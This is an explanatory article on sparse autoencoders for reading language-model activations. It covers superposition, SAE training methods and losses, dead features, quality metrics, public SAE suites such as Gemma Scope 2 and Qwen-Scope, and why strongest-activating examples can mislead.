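# Sparse autoencoders: reading what a language model represents from its activations on a dataset

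## What a model's activations are and why they are hard to read

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers call the list a dictionary and each entry a feature, and they hope that many features will match something a person can put into words. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an SAE on Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies this SAE to text datasets, reports that its dictionary has 65,536 features. For *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), Goodfire's team asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy and raised the value of a feature associated with pirate talk while it answered. Above a certain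 strength, the model answered in pirate speech.

To judge how far we can claim to have found where Llama represents pirate speech, we need to know what the model's internal numbers are and why reading them takes a second network.

### From text to vectors

A language model takes in text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or, in some scripts, a fragment of a single letter. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, passes the lists through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and then turns the last list at each position into probabilities for the next token.

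Most language models are transformers, and a transformer's layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, which is why the list for "bank" can differ after "river" and after "savings". The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts read the current list and add their own output to it:

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

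*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no computation itself. A late layer gets an early layer's results only through the stream, so the stream is a convenient place to take measurements.

An activation vector is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. A twenty-token sentence yields twenty vectors at each layer. The SAE for Llama takes its vectors from layer 50, according to Goodfire's model card. In Pythia-70M, a small model that researchers often use, a residual-stream vector has 512 entries, but in large models it can have tens of thousands. A vector is also an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as it has entries, and much of the theory of SAEs is about which way these arrows point and what happens when one adds them up.

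The MLP has its own activations, which are the outputs of its neurons. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries and applies a simple function to it. In the simplest case this function is the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. So a neuron is off for some tokens and on for others, with varying strength. The obvious way to read a model is to collect the texts that switch a neuron on and see what they have in common.

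There is even less to go on when interpreting the entries of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the weights of every layer to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before but has completely different entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found the individual entries no easier to interpret than random directions.

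### Neurons with unrelated triggers

Neurons do have a fixed identity, because the ReLU acts on each one separately. Some are easy to read, but many are not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that has an MLP. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer can't tell which of these is present just from seeing the neuron activate. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

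A model can also represent a concept without having a single neuron for it. The same team searched for neurons that had Arabic script among the twenty examples that activated them most strongly. They found only one such neuron, and only one of its twenty examples was Arabic. The neuron whose activity best tracked their SAE's feature for Arabic script responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The SAE still learned that feature using only the values of these same neurons.

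Training can favor neurons that respond to several different situations, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small example. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and must spread its guess over three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the penalty that training tries to lower) is then ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

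Some researchers still work with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many features of transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, as essentially neurons.

### Two hypotheses about directions

The case for SAEs rests on two hypotheses that are easy to run together, though the first could be true and the second false.

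The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and the strength of the concept as the distance along that direction. The activation vectors for a passage about astronomy written in pirate speech would then contain some amount of an astronomy vector plus some amount of a pirate-speech vector. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) also argues for the hypothesis on the grounds that most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in one step. The hypothesis requires only that the model store its results in this simple format. Working out that a text is in pirate speech can still take many layers of complicated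 computation.

The linear representation hypothesis combines several ideas. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates linear storage, where the activation vector is a sum of feature vectors, from linear access, where a later layer can recover a feature's strength with a weighted sum. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

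The superposition hypothesis holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more if they can overlap a little. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the features must be linearly accessible. The residual stream is especially likely to be crowded because so many neurons add to it. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer with four neurons per dimension in each layer, 100 times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has dimensions.

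### Three features in two numbers

The smallest example is three arrows of length one on a sheet of paper, drawn from the same point and 120 degrees apart. Each arrow represents a feature. The sheet has two dimensions, so it would have room for only two features if the arrows had to be perpendicular, but this arrangement fits three.

If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the vector is the first arrow. We can read the features back by projecting the vector onto each arrow, which gives 1, −½ and −½. The two values of −½ are interference, caused by the overlap between the arrows. Because they are negative, a ReLU sets them to zero, which recovers the features' original strengths exactly.

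If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU sets the −1 to zero, which leaves the correct two features at half their true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, the same as if none were active. Two numbers can therefore represent three features only if few of them are active at once.

The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general form. Projecting an activation onto one feature's direction gives that feature's strength plus a stray term for every other feature, equal to the other feature's strength times the overlap between the two directions. If features are rarely active, most of the stray terms are zero most of the time.

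Small networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were common, a network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. For three equally rare and equally important features, the best layout is the triangle on the sheet of paper. Superposition never helps without the ReLU. These results demonstrate superposition only in tiny networks, and the same team called it very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

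### A sparse, overcomplete dictionary

If both hypotheses hold, a model's activation vectors are sums of arrows that nobody has a list of, and the task is to recover the list. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector and b is a constant offset. Each d is a direction of length one that is the same for every token, and each f is a feature activation, which measures how strongly that feature is present on this token. The dictionary is the full set of directions. It is overcomplete if it has more directions than x has entries, and the decomposition is sparse if nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. Goodfire reports that in the SAE for Llama, an average of 121 features are active on a token, which is under 0.2 percent of the dictionary.

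When features outnumber dimensions, which is called overcompleteness, many combinations of feature strengths give the same vector, and sparsity is needed to choose among them. The three arrows on the sheet of paper cancel when added in equal amounts, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 give the same vector as 2, 1 and 1, or 5, 4 and 4. With two equations and three unknowns, there are infinitely many such answers. Only 1, 0 and 0 has the fewest active features and no negative strengths. Mathematicians call this kind of recovery compressed sensing. In its exact form the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method solves every case.

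An SAE's problem is harder still, because the directions are also unknown. Sparsity helps here too. If we plot thousands of vectors from the three-arrow example, with mostly one feature on at a time, the points fall along three spokes that show the directions of the arrows. If all three features were usually on together, the points would form a cloud instead.

This way of describing data predates language models. In 1997 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the primary visual cortex uses a sparse, overcomplete code. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model in 2021. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge then showed in an interim report that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data. Their report led directly to the work of Cunningham and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders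 on two small Pythia models in September 2023. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

Bricken and colleagues followed in October, using 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer transformer and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They had tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms and chose the SAE because it can handle very large datasets and is less powerful than the alternatives. A stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE is built much like an MLP layer and should be about as good as one at separating overlapping features. By May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features.

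### What it can mean to call something a pirate feature

Three claims can hide behind the name, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the feature is active when the text is in pirate speech. Testing it involves two measures. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. A feature that is active on one in ten pirate texts and on nothing else is highly specific but has low sensitivity. Measuring either requires a set of texts and a way to judge whether the concept is present in each.

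The claim that the model uses the feature needs separate evidence. An SAE learns only from activation vectors, so its features could reflect structure in the texts that doesn't affect what the model does, as Bricken and colleagues warn. Testing this requires changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes to match, which reading texts can't show. Because the SAE's training didn't use the model's output, a matching change is real evidence. Goodfire's pirate astronomer is limited evidence of this kind, because a direction that can push Llama into pirate speech when someone turns it up may not be the one Llama relies on when a user asks for a pirate story.

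The strongest claim is that the feature is a natural unit of the model's computation and would exist even if nobody had trained an SAE. Bricken and colleagues took no position on this claim, but they found closely similar features in two transformers that started from different random weights, and took this as a hint that features exist beyond any one model. A result from Cunningham and colleagues is a hint against the claim. They varied how strongly training favoured sparsity and found a smooth trade-off between the number of active features and the accuracy of the reconstruction, with no bend in the curve that would single out one dictionary as the right one.

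*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) derives conditions under which there would be a right dictionary. The conditions are that the vectors are sparse sums of features from a fixed dictionary, and that those features occur in every combination. Any other dictionary that is efficient, both in its size and in the number of features it needs per text, must then use at least twice as many features for some texts. Real text does not contain every combination. Zhao notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the vectors can reliably separate them. For example, if every pirate in the training data were also at sea, a single feature could represent both pirate speech and sailing, and the vectors would contain no evidence of the mistake.

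## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

An SAE is trained only on a long list of activation vectors, without labels for the texts that produced them. It can learn a feature for pirate speech, for example, only if pirate speech leaves a pattern in the vectors. The pattern must also be common and strong enough that a feature for it helps the SAE reproduce the vectors accurately while using few features at a time.

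### From text to stored vectors

Researchers keep the language model fixed throughout and first choose where in it to read activations. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer entries than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold interesting, abstract features. They also hoped to reduce cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over the outputs of several layers. The residual stream contains the sum of those outputs, whereas a single MLP layer contains only its own.

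Next they run text through the model and save one activation vector per token. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and kept the vectors for 250 tokens from each, 10 billion in all. They then shuffled the vectors because those of neighboring tokens are related. Without shuffling, one long story could fill many batches in a row, with nothing like it afterwards. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, describes a similar pipeline for Llama 3 8B that fills a buffer with vectors, shuffles it, and writes it to disk to be loaded later for training. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces a set of SAEs for the company's Gemma 3 models, puts the data stored for the project at about 110 petabytes.

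Many teams also rescale the vectors by a fixed number. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on the same SAEs, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the typical length of a vector can differ between layers by orders of magnitude. Rescaling lets them use the same training settings across layers. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba also discards vectors of extreme length, which often belong to the first token of a text.

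At each training step, an optimizer uses a batch of vectors to adjust the SAE's weights slightly in the direction that lowers a loss. Bricken and colleagues trained for a million steps with batches of 8,192 vectors, just over 8 billion vectors in total, without repeating any.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation vector x into feature activations, and a decoder, which turns the feature activations into an approximation of x, written x̂:

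fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

F is the number of features. For feature i, wᵢ is a list of encoder weights, one for each entry of x, and wᵢ · x is the weighted sum of those entries. The bias cᵢ is added to that sum. If cᵢ is negative, the feature stays off until the sum is large enough to outweigh it. As before, fᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant offset. Training sets b and every wᵢ, cᵢ and dᵢ.

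The loss for one vector, in the version that Templeton and colleagues used, is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the vectors.

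If λ were zero, an SAE with at least twice as many features as x has entries could reproduce every vector perfectly by using one feature for the positive part of each entry and one for the negative part. We would then learn no more from the features than from reading the entries of the residual stream one by one. The penalty gives such solutions a higher loss. In the example of the three arrows at 120 degrees, the strengths (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) give the same vector, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second.

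The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser. Suppose a pirate feature has strength 4 and a direction of length 1. Shrinking the strength to 0.04 and stretching the direction to length 100 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A penalty on strength alone would fall by 99 percent, but strength times length stays at 4. Bricken and colleagues had solved this problem by fixing every direction's length at 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary during training, then report the product fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ as the feature activation, so activations have the same meaning under both conventions.

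The L1 penalty adds up the strengths of the active features rather than counting them. Goodfire points out that two identical features at strength ½ therefore receive the same penalty as one at strength 1, and suspects that this is why it often finds "echo" features, which are active on similar inputs.

### The three directions with numbers

We can run the three arrows through an SAE by hand. Let the directions be

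d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

and use the same numbers as encoder weights, with all biases at zero.

When the input is twice the first direction, x = (2, 0), the encoder's weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which gives activations of (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2d₁, which equals x, so the error is zero.

For the sum of the first two directions, x = (0.5, 0.87), the weighted sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the activations are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder returns half of x. The missing half has length 0.5, so interference between the two features causes a squared error of 0.25, compared with zero when only one feature is on.

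Encoder weights that differ from the directions can remove this error. Suppose w₁ is (1, 0.58), which is perpendicular to d₂, and w₂ is (0, 1.15), which is perpendicular to d₁. Neither of the first two features now affects the other's sum. The activations for d₁ + d₂ become (1, 1, 0), the error disappears, and the SAE still reconstructs inputs with a single feature exactly. But the activations for d₁ + d₃ are now (0, 0, 0.5), so the SAE misses the first feature, and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The error for d₂ + d₃ rises by the same amount because the SAE misses the second feature. The new weights therefore lower the average error only if the first two features occur together more than twice as often as the other two pairs combined. Training can fit an encoder to the combinations that are common in its data while making it less accurate on rare ones.

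Real SAEs do something similar, using one vector to detect a feature and a different one to write it back. Bricken and colleagues found three features for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The features' directions are close together, but their encoder weights point further apart, which helps the SAE distinguish them. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, reports a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder weights and its direction, where 1 would mean that they point the same way.

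### Choosing which features stay on

The L1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features, even when only one is present. For the input 2d₁, with only the first feature on, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2 rather than at the correct value of 2. A larger λ switches off more of the weak, spurious activations, but it also lowers the correct ones. Google DeepMind (2024), in its release of the first Gemma Scope SAEs, described this as a difficulty in balancing detecting which features are present against estimating how strong they are. Several newer designs separate these two tasks.

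TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. They need no penalty on strength, so the strengths don't shrink. They also let researchers directly set L0, the average number of features active on a token, whereas with an L1 penalty researchers have to try different values of λ to get the L0 they want. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or the key word in a dense sentence.

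BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch instead of to each token. With k = 50 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 50,000 largest activations across the batch, so some tokens get more than 50 features and others fewer. A token's features then depend on which other tokens are in the batch, so a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule after training.

JumpReLU SAEs have a threshold for each feature from the start. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The loss penalizes the number of active features instead of using the L1 penalty. A small change to a threshold usually has no effect on the output or the penalty, but sometimes it switches a feature on or off. This gives gradient descent no useful slope to follow, so training uses an approximate slope near each threshold.

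The table shows which activations each rule keeps for two invented tokens and four features. TopK keeps k = 2 activations per token, BatchTopK keeps an average of two per token across the two-token batch, and JumpReLU uses a threshold of 0.5 for every feature.

| Rule | Token A: 2.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Token B: 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | all four | all four |
| TopK | 2.0, 0.3 | 1.5, 1.2 |
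| BatchTopK | 2.0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |
| JumpReLU | 2.0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |

McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives at balancing sparsity and accuracy. They also changed its penalty to grow with the squared distance from a target L0, which gives them some of the control over L0 that TopK provides. In 2024, Goodfire kept the plain ReLU because TopK and JumpReLU SAEs seemed to have some features that are active very often. A feature active on a third of all tokens is unlikely to represent something as specific as pirate speech. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on such features, and report that an aggressive version eliminated every feature active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

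Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, address feature absorption, a problem with large dictionaries. A large SAE may learn a narrow feature for "arrr" alongside a general one for pirate speech. Activating both on the same token reduces sparsity, so the general feature may become inactive on "arrr". A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the vector several times from nested parts of its dictionary, for example with only the first few thousand features, then with a larger set that includes them, and finally with all of them. Because the first features must also reconstruct the vector without the later, narrower ones, training favors general features that cover all their cases. This method can be combined with any of the rules above. The example code in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies BatchTopK before the dictionary cutoffs, and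 *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs with an added Matryoshka loss.

All these designs penalize an error in the activation vector equally whether or not it affects the model's output. To correct for this, McDougall and colleagues added a short final phase of training for a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. In this phase, they replaced the model's original activations with the SAE's reconstruction as the model ran, and also penalized the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones.

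### Features that are never active

Some features stop activating during training, and researchers call them dead. If the encoder's sum for a feature is negative on every vector, the ReLU outputs zero each time. Small changes to the feature's weights then don't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and training can't bring the feature back. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens.

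Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by resetting them. Four times early in the run, they listed the features that had not been active for 12,500 steps. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 vectors and drew one vector for each dead feature, favoring those that the SAE reconstructed worst. They scaled each drawn vector to length 1 and used it as the dead feature's new direction. They pointed the feature's encoder weights the same way but made them small, so that the feature would respond only weakly at first and not disturb the rest of the dictionary, though the loss still jumped after each reset.

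*Qwen-Scope* uses a gentler remedy that researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2024. It adds a loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. The Qwen team reports that almost all its SAEs finished training with a negligible number of dead features.

A low count of dead features doesn't guarantee that the rest are useful. In many of their runs, Bricken and colleagues found a separate cluster of features that were active on about one token in ten million. Almost none of these were interpretable, while almost all the more frequently active features were. In Nanda's replication, no features were dead, but more than half belonged to a similar cluster, and nearly all of those had the same encoder weights. On one input, 95 percent of the features in that cluster were active at once.

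### Measuring how good a dictionary is

L0 measures sparsity. The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's average squared error to the average squared error from always guessing the average activation vector. In the three-arrow example, suppose one arrow is on for half the tokens and two are on for the other half, always at strength 1 and with every combination equally common. The average vector is then zero and every input has length 1, so always guessing the average gives a squared error of 1. With the original encoder weights, the SAE's squared error is 0 on one half and 0.25 on the other, so it explains 87.5 percent of the variance with an L0 of 1.5.

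That measure treats all directions alike, although the model may be very sensitive to some and hardly use others. So researchers also run a text through the model, replace the activation vectors at the chosen layer with the SAE's output, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. McDougall and colleagues report the increase in loss directly. Bricken and colleagues compare it with the increase caused by setting the layer's output to zero. If the model's loss were normally 3.0, rose to 5.0 with the layer's output set to zero, and came to 3.42 with the SAE in place, the SAE would recover 79 percent of the loss. They report that percentage for the 4,096-feature dictionary they studied most closely.

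The percentage makes the SAE look better than it is, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. Removing a layer's output altogether does unusual damage to the model, so almost any replacement looks good by comparison. In informal tests, a small MLP trained from scratch reached similar figures.

SAEs that explain similar shares of variance can differ in how much they damage the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs explained roughly the same share of variance, but those on the residual stream did the most damage. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found nearly the opposite ranking in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with attention outputs doing worst. The two teams studied different models and recorded the attention outputs at slightly different points,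 so neither ranking looks like a general rule. He and colleagues also found that raising L0 hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions.

None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand the features. Bricken and colleagues tried to use a single score based on how much information it takes to describe the dictionary and the data together, but abandoned it because it didn't match their own judgment of the features. In SAEs for a small Gemma model, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved accuracy and had no significant effect on automated interpretability scores. This gives little support to the common belief, mentioned by Goodfire, that a lower L0 makes features more interpretable. McDougall and colleagues also note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

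Some teams therefore judge SAEs by what they can do with them. In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* described a test in which the company used features to push the models toward particular behaviors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers from 0 to 10. One of the behaviors was "talk like a pirate", so the pirate feature in these examples was not discovered by chance.

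### Larger dictionaries and scaling laws

Bricken and colleagues raised the share of the loss recovered from 79 to 94.5 percent by using their largest dictionary, of 131,072 features, and a weak penalty. Larger dictionaries contained rarer features, which suggests that even their one-layer model had more features to find. They also calculated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, trained on a single larger MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion weights and might cost more to train than the language model itself.

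The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so the same amount of compute can train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer. Templeton and colleagues trained many SAEs to find the best balance. They compared them by training loss, because a low loss tended to go with interpretable features when λ was 5, though they had little confidence that loss was the best measure.

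They found that the lowest achievable loss followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing cut the loss by roughly the same proportion. The best numbers of features and training steps also grew as power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The best learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, fell as the computing budget grew. They used these trends to choose the number of steps for their largest run and the learning rates for the larger runs.

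The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance. About 2, 35 and 65 percent of the features were dead, which left around 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live ones. Going from 4 million to 34 million features therefore made the dictionary eight times as large but gave only about four times as many live features. The Qwen team's success in limiting dead features doesn't show that the problem is solved at this size, because its largest dictionaries have about 1/256 as many features as the largest one for Claude.

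Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B is much smaller, with 65,536 features. That SAE reads layer 50 and has an L0 of 121, while Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B reads layer 19 and has an L0 of 91. For both, Goodfire started from the method Anthropic published in April 2024, which Templeton and colleagues also followed.

### The SAEs available now

Anthropic built the Claude SAEs for one commercial model, whose size it has never published. Most outside researchers instead use public suites of SAEs, which cover many layers of open models, so they don't have to train their own.

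The first Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, had more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, though Google DeepMind noted that many of the features probably overlap. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. Every layer has SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Four depths have a wider choice of SAEs, with up to a million features on the residual stream and target L0s from about 10 to 150. Google's model card, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but still hopes others will find the tools useful.

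*Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026 with SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. They cover the residual stream at every layer, use TopK with k set to 50 or 100, and have between 32,000 and 128,000 features. Most are for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants.

He and colleagues filled part of that gap in June 2026 with JumpReLU SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, and promised to release the weights in the following months. The "millions" of features in their title are a total across many dictionaries, each with at most about 65,000. The smallest model has 28 layers with three places to read in each. With one dictionary of 16,000 features and one of 65,000 at every place, that model alone has almost 7 million. A count like this is a poor guide to how many different concepts the features represent, since neighboring layers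 can contain much the same ones. The 34 million features for Claude, by contrast, were in one dictionary at one layer.

| SAEs | Model | Features per dictionary | Active per token (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 | varies by run |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 |
| Goodfire, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 65,536 | 121 |
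| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes | 16,000 to 1 million | about 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, seven models | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 chat models, three sizes | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 |

Researchers already combine the suites to check a result on more than one model. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, *Qwen-Scope* and Llama Scope, a 2024 suite for Llama 3.1 8B, to study how models select the language of their answers.

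### How the training text shapes the dictionary

An SAE can learn a feature only if its training text contains enough examples. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data, or about 10 million of their 8 billion vectors. If one token in ten million were in pirate speech, the same run would include only 800 such tokens, so a pirate feature would do little to lower the average loss.

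The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Goodfire compared SAEs for the chat version of Llama 3 8B trained on different data. One used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real conversations with chatbots. Others used web text, such as FineWeb, or mixtures of chat, instructions and web text. The SAEs trained on web text learned interesting features, but these were less useful in chat applications. Goodfire thinks this is because chat models do important processing at the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation, and ordinary web text has no such markers. Its example is a feature indicating that the model should answer in a certain style. An SAE trained without conversations might learn a feature for reading pirate speech, for instance, but miss the feature indicating that the model should answer in it.

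The mixtures gave the most varied features but also far more dead and very rare ones. Many were interpretable, but they seemed much less suitable for changing the model's behavior. Goodfire suspects that features become interpretable before they become useful for changing behavior, perhaps because the encoder learns faster than the decoder. If the text becomes more varied but its amount stays the same, each feature gets fewer examples, so more features would remain at the earlier stage. Goodfire gives no figures and calls its judgment of the mixtures a qualitative impression, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The comparison also can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of too little training, and Goodfire expected mixtures to do better in larger runs.

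Later teams chose different training data. McDougall and colleagues first trained their SAEs on text like that used to train Gemma 3. For the chat models, they then continued training the same SAEs on conversations, taking users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another public collection and having Gemma write the answers. This saves computing and lets researchers compare a feature before and after the additional training. He and colleagues trained their SAEs for chat models only on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using 5 to 9 billion tokens per model. By Goodfire's reasoning, these SAEs should lack many of the features that control a chat model's behavior, though He and colleagues found some that made two of the models refuse requests more often.

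## Reading a feature from the texts that activate it

Training gives each feature its encoder weights, a bias and a direction, but no description of what it responds to. To find that out, researchers run a dataset through the model and the trained SAE and read the texts that activate the feature.

### From a dataset to a list of examples

Suppose the dataset is 10,000 chatbot replies of 200 tokens each. We run every reply through the model, take each token's activation vector at the layer that the SAE reads, and put it through the encoder. With Goodfire's dictionary for Llama, this gives 65,536 feature activations for each of 2 million tokens, or 131 billion numbers. Only about 121 per token are above zero, so we need to store about 242 million, each with its feature, strength and place in the text.

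We can then pick one feature, rank the replies by its highest activation on any token, and read the top ones with the active tokens highlighted. A model like Llama processes text from left to right, so a token's vector can reflect only that token and the text before it, and the cause of an activation may be much earlier in the text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut texts down to ten tokens on either side of an active token and found that many features no longer activated on their own examples once shortened.

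Next we draw random examples from lower in the ranking, and some texts on which the feature is inactive. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues showed random examples at four levels of activation, including zero. But randomly chosen inactive texts will hardly ever contain a rare concept, so to check whether a pirate feature misses some pirate talk, we have to search for pirate talk in another way or write it ourselves.

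Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts the results of this procedure for many open models. Visitors can search 50 million features and similar vectors by label, or enter a text and see which features activate most strongly on it. A sentence in pirate speech will activate features for English, greetings and the sea as well as any for pirate speech. To separate these, it helps to enter the same sentence in plain English too and look for features active only on the pirate version.

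### Why the strongest examples mislead

The texts that activate a feature most strongly may not show everything it responds to. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that seeing a unit's strongest-activating examples encourages people to assume that those examples represent everything the unit does.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how wrong this assumption can be. They ranked sentences by the value of one neuron in the final layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of individual songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event. In those from novels, characters pulled documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Each list suggests a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

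The team then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators judging each set without knowing whether it came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ranked sets for neurons, 82 percent of those for randomly chosen directions, and 14 percent of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of similar sentences, and which cluster it is depends on the dataset.

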